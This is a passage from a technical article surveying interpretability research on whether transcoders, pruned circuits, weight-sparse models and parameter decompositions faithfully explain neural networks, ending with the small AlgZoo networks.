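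These results bear on the account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues now think that features such as "6 plus 9 ends in 5" are accurate in a sense but miss structure in the model. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with a simple transformation, much as the small networks do with angles. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite work that traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, organised by frequency. When they removed the contributions of the transcoder features corresponding to these neurons, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

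The lookup-table account may still be true. Olah separates faithfulness from simplicity. A transcoder can capture a real mechanism clumsily, for instance by covering a continuous shape with many separate features, which is harder to read but still tells the reader something true. The features for pairs of digits did predict how an intervention would change the year in a citation, so they probably track something real, but they are only weak evidence that Haiku itself stores sums in a table.

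### Skipping a step

Olah's argument about replacing one layer at a time doesn't hold for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, shows what can happen. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it has to work out whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

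e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1. So i is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it had no active features in the second layer at all. Eight first-layer features did everything. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which i is 1, and wrote the answer straight into the second layer's output. With round weights, one such feature could be

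t₁ = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is active only when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1. Adding up four features of this kind gives the right i for all 16 inputs, without using e, f, g or h. The transcoder had turned a two-step computation into a sum of one-step ones. Separate transcoders for each layer kept both steps.

Cutting the connection between the original's two layers exposes the difference. The cut makes i always 0, but a graph drawn from the cross-layer transcoder doesn't contain that connection, so it predicts that the cut will change nothing.

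The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The concatenated vector has length √4, or 2, whereas four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. First-layer features must already be active to reproduce the first layer's output, so having them also write to the second layer adds little to the penalty and removes the need for a separate feature there.

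Adding up the lengths for each layer separately would remove the discount. The researchers had not tried this when they described the work online, but a commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how the active features were spread across the layers. The researchers also suggested letting features write only to the next few layers, perhaps five.

A lookup table for four inputs is tiny, but the same shortcut in a language model might need an impossible number of features, so the researchers looked for signs of it in real models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders trained on the same data had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the answer in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in graphs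 from separate transcoders they built up steadily with depth. The Gemma comparison is less clean because different groups trained the two kinds of transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a preliminary finding that the more a feature writes to later layers in cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the less it resembles any neuron in the original model.

The two kinds of transcoder can also give different explanations of the same behaviour. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase in the MIT software licence, Gemma continues with "sell". The cross-layer graph looks like memorisation, with features for this phrase connected mostly to the first two layers. The graph from separate transcoders has one group of features for forms of the word "sell" and another for present-tense verbs in lists. The verb features were active in 11 of 20 new prompts containing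 such lists and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made Gemma write "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder.

This is good evidence that Gemma uses something general about verbs here, since the intervention also worked on a text the model can't have memorised. But it is one example, and nobody knows the true circuit. The researchers concede that the cross-layer account could be right and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the separate transcoders.

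### Is agreement on unusual inputs enough?

Another commenter thought faithfulness was about unusual inputs, and asked the researchers to find some on which the cross-layer transcoder and the original network give different outputs. Numbers other than 1 and −1 should produce such a difference. For example, if a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, then e is 2 in the original network, so i is 1. Four shortcut features with the round weights above all stay at 0, so they give 0.

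One of the researchers liked the test but denied that passing it would show faithfulness. Two programs could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and their outputs would match on every input. The commenter replied that people could define faithfulness as they liked, but that unfaithfulness only mattered if it led to wrong predictions about unusual inputs.

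The researcher is right that these are different properties. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a network of four units that feed back into one another and a simple chain have exactly the same input-output behaviour at a fixed delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay can't distinguish them, however many trials are run, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

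The commenter's position makes sense for someone who only wants to predict what an intact network will do. But nobody can try every unusual input, and knowing the mechanism is useful largely because it is evidence about untried inputs. The mechanism also matters to anyone who wants to change the network, because editing a step the network doesn't take has no effect.

Researchers had seen simplified models fail on unfamiliar data before transcoders were common. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict which closing bracket comes next in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. An attention head weights each earlier position by comparing a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from the earlier one. The paper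 reduced the second layer's query and key vectors to the few directions that account for most of their variation, a common way to make them readable.

With only four directions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for harder cases. Those distinctions accounted for little of the variation, so keeping only the directions with the most variation removed them.

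A different simplification erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating the original model's accuracy. Friedman and colleagues made the attention head attend only to its highest-scoring position. The simplified version matched the original well until the nesting went deeper than in training. On that deeper nesting, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version was slightly more accurate.

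Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for a head that helps to copy words from earlier in a function. Simplifying it left 75% of predictions about repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable gap, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The models were small and they simplified one head at a time, so we can't tell from these figures how large the problem is in a current language model. The results show that the problem can occur even when the fit score is nearly perfect.

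### Many explanations that pass the same tests

So far, each replacement has been compared with one true mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would pick out one explanation even if researchers could examine every candidate. They used networks small enough to make that possible. The first had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

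XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, such as "a or b, and not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and NOT and have at most three levels. They then imitated the two main strategies in the field.

The first strategy looks for a part of the network that does the job and then interprets it. This search found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each one, there were on average 535.8 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. The second strategy starts with a formula and looks for neurons that behave like its parts when their values are swapped between inputs. With only two formulas, this search found 159 places in the network that passed the test perfectly, including at least one for each formula.

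The staircase network from earlier shows how one neuron can have several labels. Its neuron A takes the values 0, 1 and 2. An observer who counts A as on when its value is above 0 will label it "at least one switch is up", and one who counts it as on only above 1 will label it "both are up". The second label fails here because neither neuron would then separate "no switch up" from "one switch up", and the light depends on that distinction. In networks with more neurons, more of the possible labellings preserve the distinctions the output depends on.

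Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation with the first strategy. Teaching a network several operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that worked.

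Some of this multiplicity is less worrying than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and with only four possible inputs, a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using sets of words that differed in frequency. The circuits looked different, but connections found for one set generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Apparently the search had chosen arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits could not replace one another.

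Larger models also have very different circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. They penalised overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time when the rest of the network's connections were switched off. Removing either one from the full network reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance. Neither circuit is simply a backup, because the network failed even with most of the other one in place. A circuit's success in isolation is therefore poor evidence about its role in the intact network.

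### Choosing an explanation by its purpose

Whether non-uniqueness undermines an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues allow for a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Williams and colleagues go further and recommend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding a system often takes several models made for different aims.

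Pluralism doesn't fully explain the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues kept the aim and the kind of simplification fixed and still got thousands of explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single one out either. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or to give a causal reason for leaving a part out. These tests would rule out many small circuits that work only in isolation.

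Choosing between two explanations is a matter of convenience if they agree about everything a person might do with them. When they predict different results from some change to the network, making that change can show which one is right. The carrying and table adders had the same outputs until the wire broke, so breaking the wire distinguished them. Having several explanations that fit is a serious problem when people need to know which is right but can't carry out the test that would tell them.

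It also helps to claim less. If intervening on a group of neurons changes a network's answer, that supports the claim that these neurons influence the answer, but not that they are the only ones that do. Cammarata's essay reports that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried a similar intervention on three smaller models with groups of 12 neurons, and measured all 4,096 subsets of each group. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the answer to the Lion King riddle. Across all the riddles, the whole group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

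It is easier to establish that a small circuit exists than that it is the only one. He et al. tested 223 claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of them with a fixed limit on the chance of error. A typical circuit claim is that at least one set of two or three attention heads carries the answer, which can be true of several sets at once. Knowing one such set is enough to influence the answer, but making a behaviour impossible requires knowing every circuit that can produce it, and finding one doesn't show how many are left.

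## Explanations built from the network's own weights

Researchers can avoid the risk of an unfaithful transcoder by explaining the network through its own weights. In an ordinary language model, those weights are very hard to interpret because every neuron reads from every dimension of the residual stream. Many of these connections may also do nothing useful. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls these *interference weights*, large connections between components that never interact on real text. Some researchers therefore train networks with so few connections that a person can follow them. Others split an ordinary trained network's weights into simpler pieces that add up to the original weights.

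### One weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They began with a dense network and kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. They gradually kept fewer, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They also let only about a quarter of the activations at each point be nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

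They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each. The search attaches a switch to every *node*, which can be a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. Training adjusts the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of remaining nodes. The target loss was 0.15, which roughly corresponds to giving the right token a probability of 86%.

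In one task, the network must close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there, and the sign of that signal determines which mark the network predicts. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a reader might have found the circuit's nine connections without knowing the task in advance.

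Circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Keeping only a circuit's nodes preserved performance on its task, and removing only those nodes severely reduced that performance.

The best evidence comes from an explanation that passes the intervention test by predicting errors nobody had noticed. It describes a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a nested list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the network should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tried long lists on the full network, and it did make this mistake.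 They also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and neurons and channels left out of their account add another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without starting from the task.

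Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have a describable role over all text, without choosing a task first. They removed one weight, collected the places where the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to pick out such places. Then they restored the weight only where the program said it mattered:

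recovery = 1 − (L_restored − L_intact) / (L_removed − L_intact)

where each L is the network's loss in that condition. A description passed if it recovered at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of all positions and to hold up on fresh text.

About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. Those two models differ in much more than sparsity, so a fairer comparison used a sparse and a dense model of the same design, both trained on children's stories. There, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. The descriptions can be more specific than a label for a whole neuron. For example, one neuron responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, including ones for single-digit,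 two-digit and three-digit numbers. But these descriptions cover only when a weight matters, and most of the nonzero weights still have none.

### What pruning can invent

A small circuit that does a task well may not be the one the full network uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated OpenAI's experiment on children's stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then gave the pruning method a task that no model could have learned. After a phrase such as "when Rita went home," the circuit had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. Predicting "she" or "he", the sensible version of the task, took about 10 nodes.

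Pruning also changed how the sensible circuits worked. The original model chose the pronoun using a head that attended back to the name. In a pruned version, that head attended equally to every token, but the model still chose the right pronoun because the head's few remaining channels were nearly inactive except on names. One node that was positive on male names in the original model was negative on female names after pruning.

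Another experiment used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". A circuit could get this right by matching the first name's gender or by using the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori pruned only on prompts where the two names had different genders, so both rules worked. The original model was also right on 81% of prompts where the genders were the same, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, and many of those produced circuits that used only the second name. These circuits almost always gave the wrong pronoun when both names had the same gender.

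A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggested why this happens. Suppose two nodes add 4 and −4 to the score of the right answer. Removing either one alone changes the score a lot, but removing both changes nothing, so the search can drop both even though they are important. With thousands of nodes to choose from, it can find combinations that produce almost any result. The commenter proposed removing random or deliberately damaging subsets of the supposedly unimportant nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

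Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with average values, so these failures may not carry over to OpenAI's circuits. Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful, but using them produced circuits of about 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. The results are also evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. Still, a circuit's small size is weak evidence that it explains the network. The bracket circuit is more convincing because the failures predicted from it occurred in the unpruned network.

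### From sparse networks to the ones people use

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a given size, making a network sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the strongest dense ones.

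So the sparse models are useful to most people only if dense models work in similar ways. There is a little evidence that they do, because the trick with long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, as it would if they too averaged over the text. But other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with *bridges* at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on whether a line of code ends in a colon had a weaker effect. Both interventions act on the dense model itself, but the bridged sparse model is again trained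 to imitate another network, so it could reach the same activations by different steps.

This problem would disappear if people wanted to use the sparse network itself. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, designed a replacement for the MLP layer with that aim. Each layer has a huge pool of neurons without the usual nonlinearity, and a small gating network picks eight of them for each token. In its simplest form, the output for an input z is

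Σᵢ gᵢ · (w_in,i · z) · w_out,i

where the sum runs over the eight chosen neurons and gᵢ is the weight the gate gives to neuron i. Once the gate has chosen, the rest is a simple linear map. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, these layers predicted text competitively with standard designs trained with the same amount of arithmetic. They may still take longer to train, because current hardware favours dense computation.

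Schug examined the layers in a four-layer model of children's stories. The neurons the gate selects fully determine the linear map, so tokens with similar selections go through similar computations. The selection for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the selection for "Max" resembled those for other names, but the nearest matches for "wore" had no obvious connection to it. Schug also ran prompts like "The turtle was" with the gate's selections from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction only partway towards the other noun's usual adjective, perhaps because the model also stores such facts elsewhere. The effect was strongest when the swap was made at the noun itself. Without any extra training, the method shows which neurons a layer used. It doesn't explain why the gate selected them, and it doesn't make the attention layers easier to interpret.

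### Splitting the weights of a finished network

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of a trained dense network into pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the pieces should add up to the network's weights, that the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and that each should be simple. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue might be scattered over several layers. If those weights form one piece, removing it should not change the network's output on inputs unrelated to the sky.

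The method turns each requirement into a loss. The first measures the gap between the sum of the pieces and the real weights. To compute the second, the method estimates how much each piece matters on an input, runs the network with only the most important pieces, and compares the output with the full network's. The third penalises high *rank*. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind, because it responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output.

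They tried this first on a toy network that squeezes its inputs through a smaller number of dimensions and then restores them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Suppose it has five inputs and two dimensions. W then has five columns, one for each input, which can point in directions 72 degrees apart. Let each column have a length of about 1.2 and every entry of b be −0.45. W splits naturally into five pieces, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. The table shows the result when the first input is 1 and the others are 0.

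| Input | Before clipping, all five pieces | Before clipping, first piece only | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Second and fifth | 0.00 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Third and fourth | −1.62 | −0.45 | 0 |

The first piece is enough for this input, and adding any combination of the other four, at full or partial strength, doesn't change the output. On a network of this kind, Braun and colleagues' method found one piece per input, up to a small error. It also worked on toy networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, and on toy networks that spread a function over several layers.

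Each piece in this method is as large as the whole network, so the method requires far too much computing power for a language model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a version that scales better, but applies it only to small models. This version splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and randomly removes the unneeded ones during training.

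### A language model in 10,000 pieces

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into pieces, leaving out only the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. A second network estimates how much each piece matters at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each piece by a number m between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed. Training picks some values of m at random and searches for others that change the model's predictions as much as possible, then adjusts the pieces to keep these changes small. Anything the pieces don't cover goes into a remainder that must also be removable.

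The decomposition produced about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model used 205 per token on average. With all the pieces but without the remainder, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only pieces with some importance raised the loss to 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore does very well on the fit test when all its pieces are present, but the short explanations, which use only a few pieces at a time, fit much less well.

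The number of pieces also suggests that they reflect something in the network. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, about 6,500 to 7,000 were in use each time. With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. A transcoder given more features divides broad ones into narrower ones, but the weights seem to limit how finely this method can divide them.

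In the attention layers, one piece of a query matrix and one piece of a key matrix together make the model attend to recent tokens across several heads. Removing that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Analyzing each head separately would have split this one mechanism among several heads.

Researchers can edit the model by changing these pieces, because they are parts of its real weights. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction written by a piece that is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, and they had picked emoticons because the model has pieces devoted to them.

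They also traced how pieces influence one another on particular prompts. Their graphs show how strongly one piece affects the next but not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's answer from a graph alone. On the composition test, the pieces together reproduce the network almost perfectly, which is expected because they add up to it. How the pieces interact inside the MLP neurons is still mostly unexplained.

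### Why adding up is not enough

Any matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, just as 5 is 2 + 3 and also 9 − 4. In an extreme example from Bushnaq and colleagues, each text in the training data gets its own made-up piece, chosen so that it alone gives the network's output on that text. One last piece makes the total exactly equal the real weights. The model needs only one piece per text, but the pieces form a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works.

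The requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination rules this out. Putting back the pieces made up for other texts would disturb the output, so they can't count as unneeded. The case for faithfulness therefore depends mostly on this requirement, which the 67-million-parameter decomposition only partly meets. To test it, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to remove unneeded pieces and measured how much the model's predictions changed, where 0 means no change. The result was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, by which point the model gave almost no probability to tokens it had originally rated as likely.

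It isn't clear how much of this matters, because a strong enough search can break even a good explanation by adding up tiny effects from thousands of idle pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that people are likely to make in practice. That is sensible for editing a model, but it means that whether an explanation counts as "faithful" depends on how it will be used.

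The choice of test also changes the explanation. On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">". When the researchers pruned the graph of pieces by removing everything unneeded at once, the 14 pieces left gave the right answer. When they instead tested damaging combinations of removals, the same 14 failed completely. Removing two of the 14 from the full model cut the probability of ">" from 55% to 5%, so they did matter, but they were a small part of the computation. Drori found the same weakness in pruned sparse models.

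The simplicity requirement has a similar gap, because a piece of low rank can still do more than one thing. In a theoretical network that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, 64 small circuits fit into layers only 21 neurons wide, and the circuits form groups of eight, each of which adds up to a single rank-one matrix. A method that selects only for few pieces of low rank does not favor separating the eight circuits in a group. Some of their decompositions showed signs of this problem, with pieces that seemed to do two unrelated jobs depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative. Partly for this reason, they added a penalty for pieces that are needed often, which encourages such groups to split, but they aren't confident that this penalty is the best choice.

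Using the real weights rules out some errors. Every combination of pieces is a network of the original design, with the original neurons between its layers, so the pieces can't introduce a kind of computation the network can't do. But the training objective, not the weights alone, determines where one mechanism ends and the next begins.

### Larger models, looser requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues announced their method in May 2026 and called it more or less ready for models people care about, in a post read out on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Later tests by other groups give reason to doubt this. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the method to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They showed a judge model five texts, four that activated one piece of the matrix and one that activated a different piece, and asked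 it to pick the odd one out. The judge was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, but only 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. However, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai were promoting a rival method, and they decomposed single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole model.

Cao and colleagues' own method scored between 57% and 68%. It trains something like a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and ties each piece of the matrix to one feature, so that the piece is active only when the feature is. The pieces are trained to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which is easier to learn from than the distant output of the whole model. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces that most affected a chosen feature concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as much as removing random pieces did.

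To get these results, they dropped both the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights and the training against removals, after finding that these had mixed or harmful effects. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach. A single matrix multiplication has no intermediate steps to skip, which limits how far the pieces can depart from the original. But the trained encoder that switches the pieces on and off has no counterpart in the network, and the training doesn't test whether the switched-off pieces could safely be switched back on. With these trade-offs, they could decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters.

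The largest network that anyone has treated in this way is Qwen3.5-27B, though again only one matrix of it. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated the matrix as a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A · B

Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. Fitting the two matrices took less than 1% of the data that a transcoder needed for the same accuracy. The resulting circuits also had fewer connections at the same performance. Yan and colleagues also tried Bushnaq and colleagues' original objective on single matrices, but couldn't make it accurate enough to include in the circuit comparison.

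They also replaced all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once. The small errors built up from layer to layer, so they retrained the nonzero entries of A and B to predict text. That repaired much of the damage, but the retraining rewards good predictions and doesn't keep A · B close to the original network's matrix.

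## A 432-parameter network that resists full explanation

Researchers can't fully explain even a network with 432 parameters, whose weights would fit on one printed page. By comparison, the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into 10,000 pieces has 67 million parameters. The small network's only task is to find the second-largest number in a list of ten. Researchers have formulas for several of its neurons, but they can't explain why it gets the right answer 95.3% of the time.

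Jacob Hilton presented this network in January 2026 in *AlgZoo*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, which looks for ways to calculate what a network will do from its weights. The network belongs to a collection, also called AlgZoo, of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in four families that each learned a different simple task. Hilton thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones. Large language models can do these tasks easily, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should expect to explain networks like these along the way.

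### Finding the second-largest number

The network is *recurrent*, which means that it reads the list one number at a time and uses the same neurons and weights at every step. For a list x₀, x₁, … of n numbers and a network with d neurons, it computes

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh · hₜ + W_hi · xₜ), for t from 0 to n − 1

scores = W_oh · hₙ

Here hₜ holds the activations of the d neurons after t numbers, and is the network's only record of the numbers it has received. W_hi feeds in the new number, W_hh carries the old activations forward, and W_oh turns the final activations into one score for each position in the list. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. W_hi has d weights, W_hh has d², and W_oh has n · d, and there are no other parameters.

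| Neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 99.99% | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

These accuracies are for lists of random numbers from a bell curve (the normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. The researchers wrote weights by hand for two neurons that always find it. At each step, one neuron receives the new number and the other receives its negative, and each also subtracts its own old activation and adds the other's. After the first number, the activations are ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. After the second, they are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The output weights subtract one activation from the other to give the first position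 a score of x₁ − x₀ and the second a score of x₀ − x₁, so the first position scores higher exactly when x₀ is smaller.

The trained 10-parameter network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which neurons are active. There are six regions of inputs, each with its own a₀ and a₁. In four of them the answer is right whenever one coefficient is larger than the other in the correct direction, and it is. The other two contain the line where x₀ = x₁, so there the coefficients would have to be equal for a perfect result. They differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the boundary between the two answers very slightly. The share of inputs that fall in the gap is

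1 / (2π · 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

and this is very close to the error rate the researchers measured. They got it with a handful of operations, while measuring such a small error rate by trial would take tens of thousands of runs.

The 32-parameter network has so many regions that checking them one by one would not be a satisfying explanation. The researchers instead used approximate symmetries in its weights to cover several regions with one check. They are less sure that this amounts to full understanding, but the approach let them write an improved version by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

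### Five neurons with formulas

For the 432-parameter network, the researchers looked for groups of neurons that receive almost nothing from the others. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turned out to form such a group. With all the small weights rounded away, their updates are

N2 ← ReLU(N2 + N4)

N4 ← ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

where x is the new number and the right-hand sides use the old activations. N2 holds the largest number seen before the latest one, or 0 if none was positive. N4 holds the amount by which the latest number beat that record. Three more neurons build on these two:

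N6 ← ReLU(N2 − x)

N7 ← ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)

N1 ← ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x)

The table follows the five formulas through a list that starts with 0.5, 2.0, 1.0 and 1.4.

| Number read | N2 | N4 | N6 | N7 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

N7 gives the distance from the latest number up to the largest so far. N6 gives the same distance with the number just before the latest left out, and N1 gives it with the number before that left out. In the last row, N7 is 0.6, so 1.4 is not the largest number. N1, which leaves out the 2.0, is 0, so only 2.0 is larger and 1.4 is the second largest.

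This suggests a method for the whole task. Leaving the largest number out of a list lowers the maximum to the second-largest number, and leaving out any other number doesn't change it. The researchers handwrote a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums, and it is 99% accurate. But it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't be doing quite the same thing. The researchers have not matched most of its neurons to those in the handwritten version. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, which makes it hard to separate them into groups, and the rounding errors grow as the formulas get more complicated.

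The five formulas would do well on the fit test, and each neuron would be easy to label accurately. But nobody could work out from the formulas that the network is wrong 4.7% of the time rather than 1% or 20%, because the errors depend on the densely connected neurons and on the small weights that the formulas round away.

### Estimating an average from the weights

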